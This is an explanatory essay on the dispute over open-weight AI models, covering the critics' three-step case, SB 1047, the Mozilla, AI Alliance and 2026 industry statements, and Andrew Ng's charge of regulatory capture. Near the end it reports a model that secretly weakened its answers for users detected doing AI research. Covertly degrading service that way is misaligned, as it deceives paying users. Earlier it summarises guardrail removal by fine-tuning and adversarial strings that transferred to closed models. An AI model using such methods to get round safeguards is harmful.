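# How open-source developers and organisations answered the safety case against open-weight AI models

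## Open weights and what the safety critics asked for

An open-weight AI model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download, run on their own machines and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Since 2023 some AI safety campaigners, researchers and officials have argued that developers should withhold the most powerful open-weight models or release them only on conditions. Companies and programmers who build on open models have replied with joint statements (Mozilla's in 2023, the AI Alliance of IBM and Meta's soon after, and an industry letter in July 2026), accusations about the critics' motives, and evidence of what open models do in practice. The critics wanted different things, and much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating their demands as the same.

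### What a developer releases

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus some fairly short code for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and whatever the model has learned is stored in them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million, while the finished weights usually fitted in a file of under 256 gigabytes. Almost anyone could therefore copy a model that very few could afford to train. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and someone leaked them to the public about a week later.

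A closed model stays under its developer's control. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), and the developer can log the requests, refuse them or close the account. Claude and the main GPT models work this way.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", though people often use the two interchangeably. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model and study how it was made. The traditional software definition also rules out licences that discriminate between users. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but its licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other large language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, called the label misleading. Mozilla's *The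 State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative now asks for. Seger and colleagues deliberately use "open source" in the looser sense, because the weights are what matter for risk and licence terms will not deter someone who intends serious harm.

Much of the later argument also concerns marginal risk, the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. A model that repeats what any library book explains might play a part in a crime, but its marginal risk would still be close to zero. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, recounts that the company deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was no more dangerous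 than models already available, and released it. They object that this comparison is a moving target, and that the company applied it under its own rules without outside oversight. The worry about the moving target seems fair, because a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could pass the test every time and still lead to a dangerous model.

### The case against releasing weights

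The critics' argument has three steps and begins with guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Anyone who downloads a model can change both its weights and the code around it. Filters are easy to remove. According to Seger and colleagues, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Removing refusals trained into the weights takes more work, because the user has to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough preparation. Giving a model a dangerous ability it never had is harder still, because that takes a suitable dataset and more computing power. Most people who want a model without guardrails can simply download one that others have modified. Petropoulos and colleagues report thousands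 of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

Open weights can also help people bypass the safeguards on other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Seger and colleagues count this as a disadvantage of openness. It is also evidence that the guardrails on closed models of that period were not very robust.

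The developer of a closed model can inspect customers' requests and the data they submit for fine-tuning, but no developer can do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's hardware. Open weights also undermine safety testing, because the results describe the model as released, and the version that causes harm may be one that someone else modified later.

Finally, releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer who finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user or withdraw the model, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version. People with bad intentions have every reason to keep the old one. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) describes tracing or destroying every copy of a dangerous model as almost impossible.

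All three steps hold, more or less, for every open-weight model, including ones too weak to hurt anybody, so they cannot show that a particular release is dangerous. They show only that if a model is dangerous, publishing its weights takes away the usual remedies. Seger and colleagues accept that openness had until then brought large net benefits, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim existing models were already too risky.

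Their case about future models also depends on openness helping attackers more than defenders. Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to favour defenders, who find the bugs and ship a fix. Seger and colleagues expect the balance to tip towards attackers as models improve, because research into a model's flaws is slow and expensive, the fixes are seldom simple, and many users will never install them. The two sides differ most over this prediction.

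### What the critics asked for

On 29 September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's office at 250 Howard Street in San Francisco. In a press notice that ran in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they demanded that Meta stop publishing the weights of its models, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". The organiser, Holly Elmore, contrasted Meta with the other leading laboratories, which did not release their weights. The protesters also used the phrase "responsible release", which could mean something milder, but their concrete demand was that Meta stop. An IEEE Spectrum report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, included the opposite view, that only an open approach could make AI trustworthy.

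Seger and colleagues asked for less that autumn. They wanted developers to withhold some highly capable models "at least initially", and gave examples of capabilities that would justify this, such as material help with biological or chemical weapons, or the ability to carry out successful cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would check for such capabilities through a risk assessment in which the testers could fine-tune the model themselves. Researchers could still have supervised access to models that failed, and those models might become safe to publish later as society's defences improved. Governments would enforce these measures where the stakes were high enough, and Seger and colleagues listed licensing as one option alongside liability law and fines.

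California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have made testing a legal requirement. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. The bill was aimed at extreme harms, such as weapons causing mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

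Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. It required annual outside audits from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation.

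None of this prohibited open weights. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written by the bill's supporters, explained that under an earlier version a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably judging it free of highly hazardous capabilities, without a government agency's approval. Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so publishing weights did not breach that duty. Even so, the bill burdened open developers more than that suggests. The tests had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards. A company that kept its model behind an API could cite its guardrails to argue that the risk was reasonable, but one that planned to publish the weights had to account for a version with the guardrails removed.

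The bill also contained something close to a marginal-risk test. According to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The later text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. Restricting the exclusion to those sources kept the baseline from rising each time somebody released another large model.

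Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, exactly a year after the protest. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection, quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. This is an argument against the bill's threshold, and it gives little reassurance to anyone who publishes small open models.

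A different demand reached Washington in July 2026. Moonshot, a Chinese company, had just announced Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a much lower price, and it planned to publish the weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to requests for comment. Much of it described efforts from the year before that other officials had blocked. These included putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which cuts foreign firms off from American business unless the government grants a licence, and an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.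 One source expected pressure through procurement rules and public campaigns rather than an outright ban. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June, fearing friction with Beijing, the administration had declined to act on an interagency panel's decision to list DeepSeek. Some officials wanted a ban, or something that would work like one, but the administration had not adopted either as its plan.

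Their reasons overlapped only partly with the critics' three steps. Within days the administration's main public complaint was distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes officials who accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model but defended open-weight models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Intellectual property theft is a serious charge, but it is unrelated to whether guardrails can be removed, and an equally capable American model would be just as impossible to recall. A joint British and American government evaluation that week found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

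No ban followed, and in August the White House settled on a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the scheme explicitly places no restrictions on open models after they are released. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but the question may not be settled. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November officials were discussing a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

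Meanwhile Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had rejected a ban and called for mandatory government testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in a week when the industry was still absorbing news that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. That makes four demands:

| Demand | Who held it | What it would mean for an open model |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Holly Elmore and the protesters at Meta, 2023 | Meta publishes no more weights, whatever the model can do |
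| Release only below a capability threshold | Seger and colleagues, 2023; Petropoulos and colleagues, in a tiered form | Weaker models stay free to download; the strongest wait, or go only to approved users |
| Testing before release | The sponsors of SB 1047, 2024; Seger and colleagues; Amodei, 2026 | The developer may publish if the results are acceptable |
| Ban by country of origin | Some US officials, according to Axios, 2026 | Chinese models are off limits in the US; American ones are unaffected |

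In practice, anyone applying the threshold would have to test a model to learn whether it falls above or below. But supporters of a threshold accept before any testing that some models should stay closed for a time, whereas under a testing rule that depends on the results.

An argument against one proposal in the table may not work against another. The benefits of open models to researchers and small firms are a strong argument against ending all releases, but a very weak one against a test that most models would pass. The argument that a Chinese company will publish something similar anyway weakens the case for any rule that binds only American developers, but it also supports the case for banning models by country of origin.

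### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how soon a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is likely to be available for download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch. The lag did not narrow steadily in these figures, since Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

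Other measurements of the lag are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which Britain's AI Security Institute found in an analysis that did not include Kimi K3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the test data was public and eight to ten where it was private. Open developers may tune their models more closely to the public tests, which would make the shorter figures understate the lag. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

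The next dangerous ability may not reach open-weight models on the timeline these figures imply, because a developer can always decide not to publish the weights. Transformer expected Chinese companies to reach dangerous capabilities within about six months of July 2026 and to stop releasing their best weights soon afterwards. It cited a Reuters report that Beijing was already considering restrictions.

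## The joint statements of Mozilla, the AI Alliance and the 2026 industry letter

### Mozilla's statement and the federal consultation

The open-source side first answered as a group on 31 October 2023, a month after the protest outside Meta's office, with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI the day before, and the British government's AI Safety Summit, with existential risk high on its agenda, was due to open the day after. The statement's 1,821 signatories included people who seldom agree. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral signed alongside Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of AI Now, whose organisations often criticise technology companies. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan also signed.

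The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but say the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They want openness to speed up independent research into AI's capabilities, risks and harms, help the public and regulators keep watch on large systems, and lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

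The signatories reject the idea that tight proprietary control is the *only* protection against harm to society at large, calling it "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Seger and colleagues could have agreed with that, since they wanted to hold back only some models. The statement does not mention weights, and the signatories admit to "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released", which probably helps explain why so many people could sign. But the critics were asking whether a developer should publish a particular model, and the signatories had no common answer to that question.

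Mark Surman of Mozilla and another signatory were more specific a week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They wanted regulation to hold companies accountable for harm but opposed licensing large language models because they thought this would concentrate power further. They preferred "responsible release", a phrase the protesters at Meta also used, to shutting down open-source AI. They also welcomed an instruction in Biden's order for the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

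Mozilla took part in that consultation. In March 2024, it and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, organised a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with nearly 50 signatories from civil society and academia. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories argued that open models bring large benefits, that policy should focus on how people use AI, and that the government should actively promote openness. They also wanted officials to judge open models by their marginal risk, and cited work from Stanford and Princeton that stressed how little evidence there was of risks specific to open models.

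This was a better argument than the one in the 2023 statement because others could check the research. But limited evidence of harm may mean either that the models are harmless or that few people have looked for harm. Kevin Bankston of the Center thought the benefits of open models were "rather clear" but their added risks were not, so the government should be very cautious about regulating them. Someone worried that a release can't be undone could take the same uncertainty as a reason to be cautious about publishing models.

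The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, published its report in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act on it. Mozilla and its allies had the result they wanted for the time being, but a sufficiently dangerous model could still lead the government to impose restrictions.

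### The AI Alliance and Meta

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023, as PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* reported. Its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included AMD, Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face, CERN, NASA and many universities. Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

The AI Alliance began with a work programme and hardly argued with the critics. Members planned to build benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, develop open models in many languages and for science, improve the software for AI chips, support teaching and research, inform policymakers, and encourage open development through events and other initiatives. They promised to identify specific risks and reduce them "before putting a product into the world", but did not discuss what might happen to an open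 model after its release.

The Alliance has since grown to 205 organisations in 29 countries, with more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. It now consists of two non-profits, one for research and education and the other an industry association that can also raise money and do advocacy. Its benchmark work includes GEO-Bench-2, for models that analyse geographical data, which is useful but has little to do with the misuse that worries the critics.

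The Alliance's main project in 2026 is Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared model across institutions that keep their own data. Each site trains a copy locally and sends only its weights to be merged. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports the first results, from sites in India, Australia and the United States. Merging half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had faster hardware, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. Training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The Alliance hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the money, data and computing power.

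The AI Alliance took a harder line than Mozilla on SB 1047. In August 2024 Mozilla (2024), the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that they supported responsible development but wanted changes to protect the open-source community. The Alliance favoured a veto, arguing that the bill would burden open-source developers, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. These are real drawbacks, but the Alliance's short statement did not address whether a covered model could help someone cause mass casualties, or how its developer should find out. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) also opposed New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, which the state enacted anyway.

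Meta became less consistent about releasing weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as "a clean break" from the open Llama family. That August it returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of laptop-sized models. Nolan (2026), reporting the release in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, wrote that the company's commitment had "blurred" over the previous year. In a 6,500-word essay accompanying the release, Zuckerberg presented American open models as the way to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot, and opposed restricting access to Chinese ones.

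In October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, under a licence that lets many developers use it for free but limits commercial use. Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

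Meta, a co-founder of the AI Alliance, now checks its models against a threshold, publishes some and withholds its best. This is fairly close to what Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023, except that Meta sets the threshold itself and may also have commercial reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed.

### The letter of July 2026

While the Trump administration was debating how to respond to Chinese open models, American companies organised a much larger show of support for open weights. Their letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with coordinating it and reads it as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on open weights. Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed at the start. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that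 Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, joined over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI all signed, though none had been part of the AI Alliance's launch. Anthropic joined neither effort and published its own position.

The signatories, who include Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face, concede more than those of Mozilla's 2023 statement did. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They also accept the critics' point about irreversibility, acknowledging that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

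They still think prohibition would be the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrower legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models.

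The signatories' request for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is hard to reconcile with their concession that nobody can recall a released model. A rule that waits for harm would apply only after copies are already out. Testing before release could demonstrate the danger in time, and the signatories do praise evaluation and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But they do not say who should run such tests or what should follow from a bad result, so a company could sign the letter whether it supports mandatory testing or opposes any testing law.

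Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that develops open tools for cybersecurity. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that the members included Microsoft and IBM but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The alliance later grew to more than a hundred members. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* accepts that people can misuse open models or strip their guardrails, but adds that such risks are "not unique to open systems". It doesn't mention the loss of control that the July letter had just conceded. Nvidia asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions, but it also says the world needs closed models. Its first contribution to the alliance, NOOA, is a framework meant to make AI agents easier to test and trace.

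The main argument had changed a good deal since 2023. Mozilla's signatories wanted openness to be a "global priority" and put research and public accountability first. The AI Alliance called itself "decidedly international". The companies that signed the 2026 letter wrote about American leadership, and argued for cheaper access, competition and customers' control over their own data before addressing safety. Neither competition nor American leadership was an entirely new theme. Mozilla had warned in 2023 that bad regulation could concentrate power, and its comments to the Commerce Department the next spring had described openness as a pillar of American technological leadership.

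The change must be partly due to the audience, since an appeal to global accountability would probably have done little to persuade officials worried about China. The signatories were also different. The 2026 list consists of companies and a few non-profits, with none of the universities or science agencies that helped found the AI Alliance. The AI Alliance has itself moved towards "sovereign AI", the idea that countries and organisations should own and control the AI they use, which it applies to India as well as the United States.

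The shift from accountability towards competition and national leadership weakens the reply to the critics. Accountability is a safety argument, because outsiders who can examine a model may discover that it is dangerous. Competition and national leadership are good reasons to want open models in general, but they don't help anyone decide whether a particular model is safe to publish.

### The comparison with open-source software

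The 2026 industry letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, who let anyone study and improve their code and whose successors now maintain much of the internet's software. Surman and his co-author had pointed to Linux and Firefox in 2023. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), published the same week as the letter, makes the same comparison. The reasoning in each case is that openness made software more secure and will do the same for AI.

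Open code helps security when someone reads the program, finds the faulty lines and proposes a replacement. Others review the change, the maintainers publish a new version, and users install it. With model weights, this process fails at the first step. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, none of them written by a programmer, and nobody can search them for the part that would help with a cyberattack the way they might search a web server's code for a bug. Researchers can work out some of what happens inside a model, but not enough to certify that it lacks a dangerous ability.

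Surman and his co-author gave an example of open source exposing flaws in AI by linking to a report on ShellTorch, a set of vulnerabilities that left AI servers open to attack. Those flaws were bugs in the ordinary code of the tools around the models.

Weights are in some ways more like a compiled program than source code. The closest equivalent to source code would be the training data and training code, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish in full. LeCun, who advises the AI Alliance on Tapestry, makes a related complaint about open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

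A weaker version of the scrutiny argument still holds. People find flaws in models mainly by experiment, and open weights allow many more experiments than an API does. Outsiders can record what happens inside the model, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities, and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. The researchers who used two open models to get past the guardrails of closed ones did this kind of work and exposed a weakness that the closed models' developers needed to know about.

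The comparison with open-source software is weakest on repair. Nobody can recall old copies of open-source software either, and many people run versions with known holes. But a hole in a web server mostly endangers whoever runs the server, so they have a reason to install the fix. If a model's flaw is that it will help with an attack, the attacker is the one running it and wants to keep the flaw. The comparison works much better for faults that hurt the user, such as biased answers or a hidden backdoor, because the people who find the fault and the people who need the fix both want it repaired.

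Supporters of open weights can defend them without claiming that weights can be read like code. The signatories of the July letter point out that attackers can also breach or misuse closed models, and that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Nvidia adds that security depends on the whole system around a model, including permissions, logs and filters, and that defenders can inspect and improve open versions of all of these. Nvidia's argument seems right for a hospital or a bank that runs its own agents, but these safeguards do not help much against someone who downloads the weights and leaves the filters out. The letter's point about closed models is stronger, since a developer could no more recall stolen weights than published ones. Keeping weights secret is therefore an imperfect protection, and how much protection is lost by publishing them will depend on the model.

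### What the signatures can show

The lists of signatories are decent evidence of how widely people and companies oppose a ban on open weights. In 2023 Mozilla brought together company founders and some of the industry's regular critics to sign a statement that required little compromise from any of them. In the 2026 letter, hundreds of companies publicly opposed a ban while the government was still deciding its position. Google and OpenAI committed to little by signing, because the letter did not oblige them to publish a model.

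A company's absence is harder to interpret, because companies skip joint projects for many reasons, only some of which have to do with whether they agree. OpenAI signed the July letter but did not join Nvidia's alliance. Anthropic stayed out of both, yet SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic had all joined an earlier security coalition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024).

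Others can also use a joint statement for purposes that its signatories never agreed on. House Science Committee Democrats cited the Mozilla statement in a letter that warned about SB 1047's effects on competition. The Mozilla signatories had signed before the bill existed, and they had disagreed openly about how developers should release open-source AI.

The number of signatories can't settle whether openness makes powerful AI safer, either. Four days after the July letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The two positions are compatible, and OpenAI signed one letter while its chief scientist signed the other. But anyone who takes 270 companies as evidence that open weights are safe should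 also give some weight to the 1,324 employees who think AI development may need slowing down. Neither group ran an experiment for its letter, and the signatures don't affect the quality of the Stanford and Princeton research that Mozilla and its allies cited in 2024.

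## Andrew Ng's charge of regulatory capture and the lobbying record

The joint statements argued mostly about policy, but Andrew Ng questioned why large companies were warning about AI. Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, co-founded Google Brain, Google's early deep-learning team, and the education companies Coursera and DeepLearning.AI. He also taught Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, at Stanford. On 30 October 2023, the day before Mozilla published its statement, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

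### Ng's argument

Ng's argument starts with revenue. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that a company that has spent billions training a model has a problem when someone else gives away a comparable one. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up Profits* quotes a leaked 2023 memo, apparently by a Google researcher, that had already described open-source AI as a faction "quietly eating our lunch".

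Licensing and reporting duties would help such a company because they burden its smaller rivals most. Lawyers, audits and paperwork cost a start-up a much larger share of its budget than they cost Google. Open developers face a further risk if the law holds them responsible for what strangers do with their models. Ng also distrusts rules triggered by a set amount of training compute. In a passage that ajitjaokar quotes in *Regulatory Capture*, he warns that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", so a threshold that covers only the largest companies now will eventually cover small ones. He also expects governments to make the duties heavier over time.

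Ng thinks the fear of extinction gives legislators a reason to impose such duties. In the 2023 interview he blamed two bad ideas, that AI could make humans extinct and that burdensome licensing would make it safer. He said that together they led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown*, 2023). Companies that would rather not compete with open source therefore gain by spreading the fear.

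That December Ng repeated the charge to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) argued that licensing and heavy reporting duties would "pull up the ladder" behind large companies. He added that non-profits can raise money to fight dangers they have invented, and that individuals gain attention and speaking fees. He accepted that some of the people who spread these fears were sincere.

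The economic part of Ng's charge is hard to dispute, but the political part is weaker, partly because of what Ng himself reported. Ng (2023) wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!*, a letter in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, that few of the senior American officials he spoke to took extinction seriously, and that the subject tended to make them roll their eyes. They worried about disinformation, and some wanted to keep open models from America's adversaries. If he was right, fear of extinction can't have had much influence in Washington. He thought European officials took it more seriously, and he objected to the reporting duties that the EU's AI Act would place on developers of general-purpose models.

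Showing that a company would profit from a belief also does not prove that it spreads the belief for profit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His case doesn't explain why Altman spoke as he did, but it shows that the warnings had sources other than corporate strategy. Elon Musk replied that the risk came from giant computing clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

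### Regulating applications instead

Ng supports some regulation. In his Senate statement, he distinguishes a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could power a laboratory making a bioweapon. He would regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, but not motors. By the same reasoning, governments should regulate an AI system that diagnoses patients or underwrites loans, but should not treat a model as dangerous because it took a lot of computation to train.

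He also wants products with more users to face heavier regulatory duties. He compares a company whose chatbot has 100 million users with a research project that has 100. If each user has a one in 100,000 chance of suffering serious harm from a bad answer, the company should expect to harm 1,000 people, while the project will most likely harm nobody. If complying with a rule costs $1 million, the company pays one cent per user and the project pays $10,000. Exempting the project gives up almost no protection and lets a newcomer survive long enough to compete. Ng would also require large platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists enough information to spot problems.

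Regulating AI products by their number of users works well for harms that add up across users, such as misinformation or bad medical advice, but much less well for the harms that worried critics of open weights. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous with only 100 users if one of them wanted to make one. The developer of an open-weight model may not run a service, so the developer's measured reach could be zero while thousands of people use copies of the model. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack also has no product for a regulator to inspect.

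Ng's answer is to intervene elsewhere. He told the Senate that making and spreading a bioweapon still takes difficult laboratory work, even with AI's advice, and compared this to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. He wanted government scientists to list the steps an attacker would need and estimate the chance of each, so that regulators could block some of them. This plan is reasonable and would be useful whatever happens to open models. But it depends on the remaining steps staying hard as models improve, and someone would have to test the models to check this.

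### Ng's letters of 2026

By March 2026 Ng was describing an "anti-AI coalition" that had shifted its message away from extinction. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) cites a British group's study of messages meant to alarm people about AI, which found that extinction had largely failed, while warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children worked better. Ng took each of these subjects seriously and said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction. He objected to organisations that choose whichever message is most effective, including, he said, big AI companies that call AI dangerous to block free competitors. He compared them to oil companies, which he said had spent years stoking fear of nuclear power. He also backed a White House proposal for federal rules that would override state laws limiting AI development.

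Ng's charge had become broader and harder to test. In 2023 he had named one fear and one policy, licensing. By 2026 almost any warning from a large AI company could count as part of the campaign.

He took some warnings seriously. On 1 June the White House issued an executive order that, among other things, set up a voluntary scheme for leading laboratories to share their models with the government. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, called the order a close call but "a reasonable compromise". It followed the release of Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in code. Ng expected such models to make software safer in the long run, but accepted that attackers might exploit flaws before defenders could fix them. "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk," he wrote. He worried that a real risk would give lobbyists a stronger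 argument for excessive rules, such as those in American states that require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair.

Later that month Ng criticised a company's restriction, not a legal one. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more guardrails, and had limited developers' ability to use it to build competing language models. At first the company secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing research on language models. After a backlash it began telling them, but it kept the restriction. Ng thought the limits on hacking and bioweapons were justified. He thought the limit on AI research used safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, and that Anthropic had itself built on research other people had published freely.

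This is probably the best evidence for Ng's view of Anthropic, because the restriction falls on the people most likely to compete with it. Anthropic can offer a safety reason, since Quartz (2026) reports that the company's policy framework lists AI-accelerated AI development among four catastrophic risks. That might justify refusing some requests, but it is a poor reason for secretly giving paying customers worse answers. Still, companies also restrict competitors without citing safety. Mark Zuckerberg has never been among the executives warning about extinction, yet Meta restricted competitors in its Llama 2 licence.

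Soon afterwards the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the controls followed a dispute over how serious a security vulnerability was, and both models were offline for nearly three weeks. Ng opposed the controls too, although he thought marketing a product as frightening made such a reaction more likely. The controls suggest that any attempt by Anthropic to capture its regulator had made little progress.

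### What capture would predict

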